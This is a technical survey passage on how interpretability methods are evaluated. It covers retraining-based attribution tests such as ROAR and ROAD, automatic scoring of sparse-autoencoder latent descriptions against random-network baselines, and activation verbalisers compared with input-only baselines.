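The left side limits the accuracy that a new network can reach. The first term on the right is the class information in the remaining pixel values, which the test is meant to measure. The second is the class information in the mask. The last is the class information that the mask would add if x′ were already known. If the filling colour is easy to recognise, the mask can be recovered from x′, so the last term is zero and the left side includes all of the mask's class information.

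To measure the leak, they trained a network to classify the small photographs in CIFAR-10 into ten classes from masks alone, without pixel values. With masks from a smoothed version of integrated gradients, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for full images.

Leakage always raises accuracy. This lowers an explainer's score if the test removes the highest-ranked pixels and treats low accuracy as good, but raises it if the test removes the lowest-ranked pixels and treats high accuracy as good. Rong and colleagues compared four variants of integrated gradients, and the smoothed one came last when they removed the highest-ranked pixels and first when they removed the lowest-ranked ones.

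### Better scores from blurring

Another criticism of ROAR is that an explanation can score better by losing information about the model. Song, Cha and Seo (2026) prove this in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* with two coin flips, X₁ and X₂, where the label equals X₁. The model is assumed to rely on one of them, with equal probability, and the original explanation ranks that one first. Only removing X₁ destroys the information about the label. An explanation that always ranks X₁ first therefore gets a perfect score, even though it contains no information about the model.

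They could choose this replacement only because they knew that X₁ was the label, so their experiments with ordinary image filters are more relevant to practice. They blurred attribution maps and ran ROAR again on three image datasets. A Gaussian blur improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the network. But it could make a noisy map more accurate, so the improvement is not necessarily spurious.

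Their comparison of two random masks avoids this doubt because neither mask depends on the network. On a dataset of bird photographs, accuracy was 71% after a random half of the pixels was removed, but 28% after one random rectangle of the same area was removed. A new network can presumably use neighbouring pixels to make up for scattered missing ones, but not for a large missing block. This may partly explain the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, since Hooker and colleagues observed that these methods seem to remove whole objects.

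### Recomputing the explanation after each removal

*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) addresses redundant features with Recursive ROAR. This method masks 10% of the words in each text, retrains the model, explains the new model, and uses that explanation to choose the next 10%. In the four-feature example, the second model has to use x₂, so a faithful explainer now ranks x₂ first and accuracy falls to 50% after two removals.

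The score is the area between the accuracy curves for random masking and for the explainer, as a percentage of the largest area possible. A score of zero means the explainer does no better than random masking. The table shows results for two of the paper's eight datasets. In SNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and bAbI-3 contains questions about short artificial stories. The LSTM is an older kind of language model, and RoBERTa is a transformer.

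| Explainer | SNLI, LSTM | SNLI, RoBERTa | bAbI-3, LSTM | bAbI-3, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 36.5 | – | 77.7 | – |
| Gradient | 18.7 | 50.7 | 73.0 | 34.0 |
| Gradient-times-input | −10.7 | 41.0 | 53.9 | 22.4 |
| Integrated gradients | −13.9 | 56.7 | 25.9 | −27.9 |

Integrated gradients came last on SNLI with one model and first with the other. Madsen and colleagues conclude that faithfulness depends on both the model and the task. On long, repetitive health records, the gradient beat random masking only in the recursive version of the test.

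They state that the method evaluates an architecture, not a particular trained model. In the four-feature example, the score therefore doesn't show whether an explainer names the copy that a model uses. The rule that always removes x₁ and x₂ still reaches 50% after two steps, so the faithful explainer does no better than this rule. An explainer that names the wrong copy each time, x₂ for the first model and x₁ for the second, gets the same score.

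The method does not stop leakage either. If an explainer correctly marks "bad" in negative reviews, masking leaves the word only in positive reviews, so it now predicts a positive label. The next round can remove it there too, but only if the explainer marks it.

### Filling the gaps less visibly

Rong and colleagues try to prevent leakage by making the removed pixels hard to detect. They replace each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours (1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one) and add a little noise. With this filling, the rankings of eight explainers correlate much more strongly across different versions of the test.

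| Rankings compared | Fixed colour | Neighbour average |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked and lowest-ranked pixels removed first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| The same, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, highest first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, lowest first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

With Remove and Debias (ROAD), retraining makes little difference to the ranking, so the method skips it. This cut the time to test one explainer from 65 minutes to 33 seconds. ROAD also tests the same network that the explainer explained, which is a bigger advantage for judging faithfulness.

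But realistic filling brings back the difficulty with conditional Shapley values. In the four-feature example, x₂ is a copy of x₁, so it restores a missing x₁ exactly, and the output of f(x) = x₁ stays the same until both are removed. Filling x₁ with a random value would change the output immediately. Consistent rankings can also share a bias. Song and colleagues found that a Gaussian blur improved ROAD scores in 78 of 81 comparisons.

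Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, object that both methods remove a pixel completely or not at all. If a new model can tell two images apart by either of two pixels, its accuracy falls only when both are removed, so attributions of (1, 2) and (2, 1) get the same score. GOAR instead subtracts the whole attribution map from the image, then uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to make the result realistic, so the score also depends on the generator.

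### Keeping features and freezing the network

In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (AAAI 2026), Cai, Ardoin and colleagues trace ROAR's poor results to a gap between what a model has learned and what the data contain. They focus on negative attributions. Suppose a quarter of the images with stripes show tigers and the rest show zebras. The stripes count as evidence for "zebra", so ROAR removes them from the zebra images. In the tiger images they count against the correct class, so they get a negative attribution and stay. Stripes now occur only with tigers, and the probability of "tiger" given stripes has risen from 1/4 to 1. The extended version, *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025), contains a proof that such features become more informative. This account fits Hooker and colleagues' finding that squaring the attributions,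 which removes their signs, lifted the three basic explainers slightly above random.

Cai and colleagues instead keep the highest-ranked features and remove the rest, so high accuracy now indicates a good explanation. They also freeze the network's hidden layers and train only its last layer on the altered images, using a tenth of the training data, which is about 100 times faster than full retraining. A companion test removes the features with the largest attributions, whatever their sign. The final score is the area between the two accuracy curves.

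| Network and dataset | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Smoothed integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST | 26.0 | 39.5 | 72.5 | – |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | −1.4 | 5.2 | 20.0 | – |
| EfficientNet-B0, STL10 | −0.4 | 0.9 | 21.7 | – |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 2.8 | 9.6 | 21.5 | 30.1 |
| Swin-T, ImageNet | −5.0 | 14.4 | 3.3 | 30.1 |

Freezing is the more important change for faithfulness. Suppose an explainer wrongly returns {x₂} for f(x) = x₁. If researchers keep only x₂ and retrain everything, the new model reaches 100% accuracy. If they instead freeze hidden layers that respond only to x₁, the last layer gets no information about x₂ and accuracy is 50%. The test can still fail if the hidden layers also carry x₂, because the last layer can then learn to use it.

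The evidence that the new scores are correct is partly circular. Cai and colleagues expected integrated gradients to score best on theoretical grounds, and took the first three rows as confirmation. When the method did little better than random on Swin-T, they looked for the cause in integrated gradients rather than in the test. The test also favours integrated gradients because it replaces removed features with the same value the method uses as its neutral baseline. Since the main test rewards high accuracy, any class information in the mask now raises the explainer's score.

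### Rebuilding a predictor from the explanation

A proposal from September 2026 removes no features. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, turn an explanation of a model for tabular data into a predictor,

g(x) = constant + c₁(x₁) + … + c_p(x_p),

where the curve c_j gives the effect of feature j at each of its values. Some explainers produce such curves directly. A partial dependence plot (PDP) shows the model's average output when one feature takes a given value in every row, and accumulated local effects (ALE) add up the effects of small changes near real data. For SHAP and LIME, Selbæk and Hammer average the attributions of rows with similar feature values. They fit nothing except the constant, so a powerful learner can't make up for a poor explanation.

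One R² score compares g's predictions on new data with the true outcome y, and another compares them with the model's output f(x). R² is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for a predictor that does no better than always predicting the average, and negative for one that does worse.

A variation on the four-feature example shows how the separation can help. Suppose the outcome always equals x₂, the model is still f(x) = x₁, and the two features differ in 10% of rows. If both values are equally common, the variance is 0.25, so a predictor that is wrong only in those rows has R² = 1 − 0.1/0.25 = 0.6.

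| Predictor rebuilt from the explanation | R² against the outcome | R² against the model |
|---|---|---|
| g = x₁ (faithful) | 0.6 | 1 |
| g = x₂ | 1 | 0.6 |

The next table gives averages from real datasets and four types of model. The scores against the outcome are AUCs from the classification tasks.

| Predictor | AUC against the outcome | R² against the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 0.917 | 1 |
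| Spline model fitted to the outcome | 0.900 | – |
| SHAP | 0.895 | 0.798 |
| PDP | 0.890 | 0.702 |
| ALE | 0.870 | 0.713 |
| LIME | 0.845 | 0.540 |

The spline model is also a sum of single-feature curves, but Selbæk and Hammer fitted it to the outcome without using the model being explained or any explanation. It scores higher than every explanation in the first column, so a high score there is not evidence that an explanation is faithful to the model. The scores in the second column do depend on what an explanation contains. When Selbæk and Hammer shuffled the values within each SHAP curve, R² fell from 0.798 to −0.416.

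Agreement with the model's outputs is still a modest test of an explanation. As a control, Selbæk and Hammer built curves without an explainer by averaging the model's outputs at similar values of each feature. With a weight fitted for each curve, this control scored 0.781, compared with 0.805 for PDP and 0.823 for SHAP. Sums of single-feature curves also can't represent interactions, so even a correct explanation of a model that computes the XOR of two independent coin flips would score 0.

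The two scores can differ only where the model's output differs from the outcome. In the original four-feature example, the output and the outcome always match, so the false explanation g = x₂ scores 1 on both. On rows where someone has flipped one of the two features, the explanation's R² against the model is 1 − 1/0.25 = −3.

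## Automatic scores for descriptions of internal features

Feature attributions explain a model's output in terms of its input. To explain what happens in between, researchers describe what individual internal parts of the model respond to. A large language model has too many parts for people to describe by hand, so other language models write and score the descriptions. These automatic interpretability scores measure how well a description predicts when a part is active. They can be high even for parts of an untrained network.

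### Sparse autoencoders

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each layer it represents each token as an activation vector x, a list of n numbers. A single position in this list, called a neuron, often responds to several unrelated things. The superposition hypothesis offers a reason: a network may represent many more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the n-dimensional space. Then

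x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + a_m f_m,

where f₁ to f_m are the directions and m is much larger than n. Nearly all of the coefficients a₁ to a_m are zero, because few concepts are present at any one token.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to recover these directions. Its encoder computes a long list of latents,

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc),

and its decoder rebuilds the activation vector from them:

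x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|z_j|, the reconstruction error plus a penalty that keeps most latents at zero. Some architectures, such as TopK, drop the penalty and keep only the k largest latents. The encoder's weights determine when a latent is active, and the decoder's weights give the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on the language model Gemma-2-2B, whose activation vectors have 2,304 numbers. In a typical SAE, about 160 latents were active at each token.

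If the method works, each latent corresponds to one concept that the model represents, and an accurate description of the latent explains a small part of the model's mechanism.

### How a language model scores a description

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata et al., 2023) introduced the scoring method for neurons, and SAE researchers adopted it. It has three steps.

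1. Run the model on a large collection of text and save the passages where the latent is most active.
2. Show these passages to a language model, with the active tokens marked, and ask for a short description, such as "terms related to measurements and quantities".
3. Give the description and some new passages to a scorer, usually also a language model, and compare its predictions with the latent's actual activity.

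The last step has three common versions. In simulation, the original version, the scorer predicts how active the latent is at every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual values. In detection, the scorer decides which passages activate the latent. In fuzzing, each passage has some marked tokens, and the scorer decides whether they fit the description.

Detection and fuzzing come from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), which found them at least five times cheaper than simulation. It also reported rank correlations with human scores of 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

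The mix of test passages affects what a score means. The benchmark *SAEBench* (2025) uses a version of detection with 14 passages per latent, 10 random and 4 chosen because they activate it. If the latent is inactive on the random passages, a scorer that always answers "inactive" is right on 10 of 14, or 71%, without using the description. Korznikov and colleagues used 50 passages of each kind, so the same scorer would get 50%.

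### When a latent is active and what it does

All three versions compare a description of text with recorded activations. The activations come from the model, so the reference answer depends on the model as well as the data. But recording them doesn't require changing the model, and the score does not measure how the latent affects the output.

Suppose a network for the four-feature example has two hidden units, h₁ = x₁ and h₂ = x₂, and outputs h₁. The description "active when x₂ is 1" is correct for h₂ and gets a perfect score, but h₂ does not affect the output. The description "active when x₁ is 1" is wrong for h₂ but also gets a perfect score, because x₁ and x₂ are equal in every row of the dataset.

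There is some evidence that both problems occur in practice. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) examined GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL, using only the 0.6% of neurons that GPT-4 itself had scored as well explained. The descriptions predicted when the neurons were active with a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50. Interventions gave no evidence that the neurons causally carry the concepts in their descriptions.

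In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared interpretability scores for latents with scores on a steering test. To steer a model, they added a multiple of one latent's decoder direction to the activation vectors while the model was writing. A language model then judged whether the text expressed the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. Across 90 SAEs for three language models, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between average interpretability and average steering scores was 0.298. Ignoring ties, the two scores ranked about 65% of pairs of SAEs in the same order. When they used only latents that strongly changed the model's next-token probabilities, the correlation was about zero.

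These averages can't show whether any particular description is wrong. A latent that is active on texts about cake also doesn't necessarily make a model write about cake, so descriptions of activity and descriptions of effect are different explanations. *From Input to Output* (2026) presents an agent that writes an input description, an output description and an account of the latent's function, and scores each separately. The agent's output descriptions scored 66.7%, compared with 27.8% for an earlier method.

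### Latents of random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, extended the idea of the weight-randomisation test from saliency maps to SAEs. They compared five versions of each of several Pythia language models, which ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A model's embeddings are the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer.

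| Version | Layers | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Randomised, embeddings kept | Random | Learned |
| Fully randomised | Random | Random, but always the same for a given token |
| Before training | Initial random weights | Initial random weights |
| Control | Learned | New random vector each time a token occurs |

The random weights in the two randomised versions had the same mean and variance as the trained weights. Heap and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each layer they studied, drew 100 latents from each SAE, and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write and score the descriptions. Their main score was the AUROC for fuzzing.

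In the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. Detection gave similar results. In the smallest models, random versions scored clearly lower than trained ones, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. A high average score in a large model is therefore weak evidence that its latents reflect anything the model learned. Unlike in the random versions, a token in the control has no fixed vector, which suggests the scores depend mainly on tokens being recognisable.

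The example latents support this. In the random networks, many responded to one word, such as "trainers", "papers" or "tasks". A description that names the word is therefore correct and deserves its high score, but it would be a mistake to infer that the network had learned a concept. The wording of a description can encourage this mistake. One latent in a random network was active on "small" in all of its strongest examples, but its description was "adjectives describing size". A scorer could do well with this description too, because few random passages contain such adjectives.

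To measure how specific a latent is to single tokens, Heap and colleagues computed

H = −Σ p_t log p_t,

where p_t is the share of the latent's total activity that falls on token t, taken over its strongest examples. H is 0 if only one token activates the latent, and 3 bits if eight tokens activate it equally. In trained models H rose with depth, so later layers had latents that responded to a wider range of tokens. In random models it stayed low. Only trained models also had latents with both a high H and a high fuzzing score, meaning that one description fitted many different tokens. The control had a high H as well, but its descriptions fitted badly. H therefore isn't a measure of abstraction by itself, but together with the fuzzing score it separates versions that the fuzzing score alone doesn't.

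### Structure that a random network passes on

A random network may keep much of the structure in its input. Suppose the input vectors are sparse sums of some directions plus noise, x = Dz + noise, where the columns of D are the directions. A layer that multiplies x by any matrix W outputs

Wx = (WD)z + W · noise.

This is again a sparse sum with the same coefficients z but different directions. An SAE trained on the output can find latents for the same tokens as one trained on the input. Heap and colleagues also passed word vectors through a small random network with a ReLU layer and found that an SAE could then rebuild them with fewer active latents, so random layers may even add sparsity. They leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

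This explanation predicts a larger gap between trained and random networks if the input contains little structure that people find meaningful. Heap and colleagues cite an example that fits this prediction, in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from transformers trained on chess games than from random ones. A word is already meaningful before the first layer, but a chess concept such as a knight fork depends on several moves and need not be rare.

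The scores also distinguished the trained network from the random one in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study of a one-layer transformer. Many of the random network's latents again responded to one token, and the researchers could find no sensible description for most of the others. It is unclear why the two networks' scores differ less in large models. Heap and colleagues suggest that larger SAEs have more specific latents, which are easier to describe.

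Other methods can distinguish trained networks from random ones more reliably. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searches for concepts in a network's own dimensions, without an SAE. Its score was 0.801 for a trained Qwen model and 0.608 for a random one with the same architecture, where 0.5 is chance. Of the 175 concepts tested, none reached the 0.75 threshold in the random Qwen and Gemma models, but 11 did in a random Mistral model. The paper attributes the random models' above-chance scores to similarities between the input embeddings. The test used only one random version of each model, so it does not show how much the scores vary between random versions.

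### Freezing half of an SAE at random values

Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model as it was and randomised parts of the SAE. They compared fully trained SAEs with three baselines.

- Frozen decoder: each latent keeps a random direction throughout training, and only the encoder learns.
- Frozen encoder: the encoder's weights stay random, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.
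- Soft-frozen decoder: each direction may move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.

The paper reports that these baselines match fully trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). The interpretability score is detection accuracy on 200 latents. In sparse probing, the researchers pick the latent that best separates two kinds of text, such as positive and negative reviews, and measure how accurately it classifies new texts. In causal editing, they replace latent values for "Paris" with values for "Tokyo", then check that the model now places Paris in Japan but still associates it with the French language.

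However, these numbers come from whichever baseline did best on each test. The next table gives the separate results for one architecture, BatchTopK, in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activation vectors that the SAE reproduces.

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
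| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every measure. Korznikov and colleagues ran 30 comparisons between trained SAEs and baselines, with three training runs each, over two architectures and three combinations of model and layer. The trained SAE was significantly better on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on sparse probing in 21 and on causal editing in 20. Korznikov and colleagues describe the baselines as matching trained SAEs, but "fairly close" would be more accurate.

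The soft-frozen decoder is also only partly random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of up to √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 to an orthogonal direction that the SAE has learned. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 leaves a lot of room for learning. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the limit to 0.95, which still allows a similarity of 0.31 to a learned direction, the scores for probing (0.64) and editing (0.68) fell only a little. They conclude that the tests don't require learned directions, but the result could also mean that a small learned part is enough to pass them.

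The interpretability score has a similar problem. It depends on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines, and two of the baselines have an encoder that learned from real activations. The relevant baseline for this score is the frozen encoder, which did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7. Still, random weights produced some latents that scored this high, presumably because the language model's activations already contain a lot of structure.

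Causal editing may be a poor test in some settings. Its score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same. An edit with no effect gets 0 on the first part and 1 on the second, for a score of 0.5. In the other two combinations of model and layer, trained SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.53 and the baselines between 0.48 and 0.52, so even the trained SAEs hardly beat an edit that does nothing.

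Some scores detect whether an SAE has learned anything. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared trained SAEs for images with an untrained SAE and with random activations. Only TAPAScore and scores that match latents to annotated concepts clearly separated the trained SAEs from both. CKNNA was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones. But a score based on annotated concepts has the same weakness as one based on masks or rationales.

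### Synthetic activations with known directions

The frozen baselines show that scores can be high without much learning, but they don't show whether trained SAEs find the right directions. Nobody knows the right directions for a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues generated their own activation vectors, each a sum of about 20 directions from a set of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. They gave each SAE exactly 3,200 latents and counted a direction as recovered if some latent's decoder direction was close to it.

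In the more realistic setting, some directions were active thousands of times as often as others. All four architectures explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions, while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent.

The frequencies explain much of this difference. In the distribution they used, the most frequent 8% of directions account for about 55% of activity, so an SAE can reproduce much of the data while missing nearly all the rare directions. But frequency can't be the whole explanation. When every direction was equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered 3 of 3,200 and still explained about 67% of the variance. Many different sets of directions can reproduce the same vectors fairly well.

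This is strong evidence that good reconstruction doesn't imply correct latents. It is weaker evidence about SAEs on real models, because the synthetic directions were independent, while real concepts often occur together. TopK's advantage did not carry over to Gemma-2-2B, where frozen TopK SAEs also came close to the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues present the results as a criticism of evaluation methods, not of SAEs in general.

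### Scoring without the description

A scorer may also answer correctly without using the description if the test passages contain clues to the answer. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) looked for such clues in public test sets. The largest experiment used fuzzing results from Neuronpedia, a website with descriptions of SAE latents. It covered 1,001 scoring runs for 500 random latents of GPT-2 small, with about 20 activating and 5 non-activating passages per run.

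The clue comes from how the software marks tokens. In an activating passage, it marks the tokens whose activation is at least 0.3 times the passage's maximum. A non-activating passage has no active tokens, so the software marks random ones, as many as the average number of active tokens in the activating passages, rounded up. But this average includes active tokens below the threshold, which the software doesn't mark in the activating passages. If a typical activating passage has two active tokens, with activations of 10 and 2, the software marks one token there and two in every non-activating passage.

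On average, the activating passages had 1.9 marks and the non-activating ones 3.6. Chen's rule is to answer "yes" unless the passage has exactly n marks. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on activating and non-activating passages, was 0.969. The language models that originally scored these descriptions reached 0.838.

This rule needs n. A second rule, which doesn't, answers "yes" whenever a passage has fewer marks than the most-marked passage in its run. Chen found this second rule after seeing the data, on which it scored 0.905. Chen then tested it on 500 new latents, where it scored 0.902 and the language models scored 0.844. The result was inconclusive on a small set of 27 runs for a Gemma model.

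The counting rule relies on marks that depend on the latent's real activations, unlike model-blind baselines such as an edge detector or the centre rule in the pointing game. But it doesn't use the description, so its success shows that a high fuzzing score on these passages is possible whether the description is good or bad.

Simulation tests also contain clues that can raise a score. In Neuronpedia's stored passages, the middle token (the ninth of 17) is the most active one 91.3% of the time, and a rule that always predicts activity there reached a correlation of 0.732. The test sets for the original neuron descriptions mix the passages that activate a neuron most with random ones. For 400 of these neurons, predicting each passage's true average activation for all of its tokens gave a correlation of 0.288, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulation. The comparison is not fair, because that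 prediction uses the answers, but it shows that a scorer can get a good correlation by recognising the right passages, without knowing which tokens matter.

### Did the scorers use the clues?

Chen's results do not show that the published scores are inflated. Chen tested this by giving the non-activating passages the same pattern of marks as the activating ones. Any rule that uses only the marks then has an expected balanced accuracy of 0.5, and the counting rule fell to 0.499. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B, one of the original scorers, fell by only 0.001 from 0.861, so this scorer evidently relied on something other than the number of marks.

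On newly cut passages without the position clue, a scorer called Jev reached an average correlation of 0.331 when given the real descriptions and 0.013 when given descriptions of other latents. An open Llama model with 8 billion parameters reached 0.194 and 0.019. The descriptions therefore contain information about when latents are active.

The clues did not demonstrably change rankings either. Jev's ranking of 49 latents on the stored passages correlated at 0.732 with its ranking on the new ones, and a test planned in advance detected no harm. That test may be too weak to settle the question, since it also detected no harm in any of 200 trials where Chen had planted a clue. Chen recommends reporting every score next to the score of the best rule that ignores the description. This would take little effort. The comparison with mismatched descriptions seems just as useful, because it directly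 shows how much the description contributes.

### Scores that depend on the test setup

A clue that is present in every test would not make scores unstable. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, studied the separate problem of how much a latent's score changes when researchers repeat the test with a different setup. They measured this with the intraclass correlation,

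ICC = (variance between latents) / (variance between latents + variance within a latent).

It is 1 if every latent keeps its score when the setup changes. It is near 0 if the differences between latents are mostly noise, and estimates can fall slightly below 0. These results are for a Pythia model with 160 million parameters.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
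| Random choice of passages | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Model that wrote the description | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Wording of the same description | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

When the passages were randomly chosen again, the ten best latents by simulation or detection overlapped with the previous ten about as much as chance would predict. Scores can reasonably vary with the text collection, since a latent for computer code should score differently on Wikipedia. But rephrasing a description changed fuzzing scores a lot, when it should hardly affect them. This makes fuzzing's high correlation with human scores less reassuring.

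Scores averaged over many latents were steadier, and average detection scores stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text collections. Heap and colleagues and Korznikov and colleagues compare averages, so this instability is a smaller problem for them than for someone who picks one latent because of its high score. Comparisons between SAE architectures are more doubtful, because the choice of architecture explained less of the variation in scores than the test setup did.

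A low score is also ambiguous, because the latent may have no clear meaning or the language model may have described it badly. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) proposes measures that don't use written descriptions. These measures help evaluate SAEs but can't evaluate the descriptions that people read.

### Treating an explanation as a statistical estimate

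*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes, as a general remedy, that researchers test their findings against random networks. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. The paper argues that interpretability has the same problem when a method finds explanations in random networks.

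For a score T, they would apply the whole method to the trained network and to B random networks, and compute

p = (1 + number of random networks with a score of at least T) / (B + 1).

A small p means random networks rarely score as high as the trained one. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048. With only one, it is 1/2, so a single random network can't give a significant result.

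The paper demonstrates the test on probes, which are simple models trained to predict some property from activation vectors. Probes on BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than guessing at every layer, but at no layer were they significantly better than probes on 100 random versions of BERT. For parts of speech, they were significantly better only at the middle layers. Other probes predicted the geographical coordinates of places from a Pythia model's activations. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, and random layers lowered it to about 0.38. Probes on the trained layers did slightly better than probes on random ones, and the difference was clearly significant in the last layers, so the test distinguished what the layers had learned from what was already in the embeddings.

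The test would take a lot of compute for SAEs, because each random network needs its own SAE. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one high-end GPU to train an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, so twenty random networks would take about 240 hours per layer. The paper says its recommendations need not take much compute, but only because many methods, unlike SAEs, can run on a random network without retraining anything. A statistically significant result could also be unimportant, because even a small advantage is significant if the scores vary little.

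Nor does beating random networks make an explanation correct. The paper treats this as the deeper problem and calls it non-identifiability, which means that several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well. It describes an explanation e as a simplified model that answers questions q about the network, with an average error of

L(e) = E[ D(true answer to q, answer of e to q) ].

D measures how far apart two answers are, and the average is over the questions the researchers care about. If several explanations tie for the lowest error, the researchers should report all of them or ask more questions.

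In the paper's example, two internal parts A and B both copy the input X, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. If an explanation only has to predict the network's output for each X, then "A produces the output", "B produces the output" and "A and B both contribute" are all perfect explanations. Preferring the simplest explanation does not help, because the first two are equally simple. To tell the explanations apart, the researchers need to set one part by hand. If X is 0 and they set A to 1, the output becomes 1, which rules out the explanation that uses only B. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the one that uses only A.

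Automatic interpretability scores test only descriptions of when a latent is active. To find out that h₂ has no effect on the output of the network with h₁ = x₁ and h₂ = x₂, researchers have to change h₂ and check whether the output changes.

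## Verbal descriptions of activations that can be guessed from the input

Each description in the previous section covers one latent across many texts. A verbaliser is a language model that takes the activations another model computed for a single text and describes them or answers a question about them. Its answers are easy to read, but their source is hard to identify. A correct answer may come from something the other model computed, from the input text preserved in the activations, or from facts the verbaliser learned in its own training.

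### How a verbaliser works

Researchers run the model under study, called the target, on an input and record its activation vectors at one layer. They then give a second model, the verbaliser, a question that contains placeholder tokens, and replace its activations at those tokens with the recorded ones. The verbaliser writes an answer. It is usually a copy of the target, so a given vector should mean roughly the same thing in both models.

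Patchscopes, an early method, inserts the activation of a single token into an untrained copy of the target. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) inserts the activations of every token, and first trains the verbaliser on questions and answers about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this training to about a million examples of three kinds: questions about the target's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and exercises in predicting the tokens before or after the ones whose activations the verbaliser received. Their verbalisers, the oracles, add the target's activation v to their own activation h instead of overwriting it:

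h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

Only the direction of v matters here, because the formula rescales it to the length of h.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2026) defines privileged information as information that someone can get by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. Suppose the target model reads "the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin" and the verbaliser names the New Zealand dollar as the currency. The currency is not privileged information, because anyone who reads the input can name it too. An example of privileged information would be a secret that the target model never reveals, whatever the prompt.

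### A baseline that sees only the input

Li and colleagues examined six fact-retrieval tasks from earlier work on verbalisers. They compared LIT and Patchscopes with a baseline that received the input text and the question but no activations. The same language model served as target, verbaliser and baseline, either Llama 3.1 or Ministral, each with 8 billion parameters. An answer counted as correct if the right word appeared in its first 20 tokens. The table gives the accuracies for Llama, with the Ministral averages in the last row.

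| Task | LIT | Patchscopes | Input text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Country of a dish | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Position an athlete plays | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Sport an athlete plays | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Company behind a product | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Constellation of a star | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Average for Ministral | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

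A good score on these tasks is therefore no evidence that a verbaliser conveys anything about the target beyond its input. Li and colleagues conclude that neither method outperforms the baseline. This is true on average, but LIT with Llama did significantly better than the baseline on both athlete tasks. The scoring rule may explain part of that difference, because LIT was trained to answer briefly, while an ordinary chat model may use up its 20 tokens before giving the answer.

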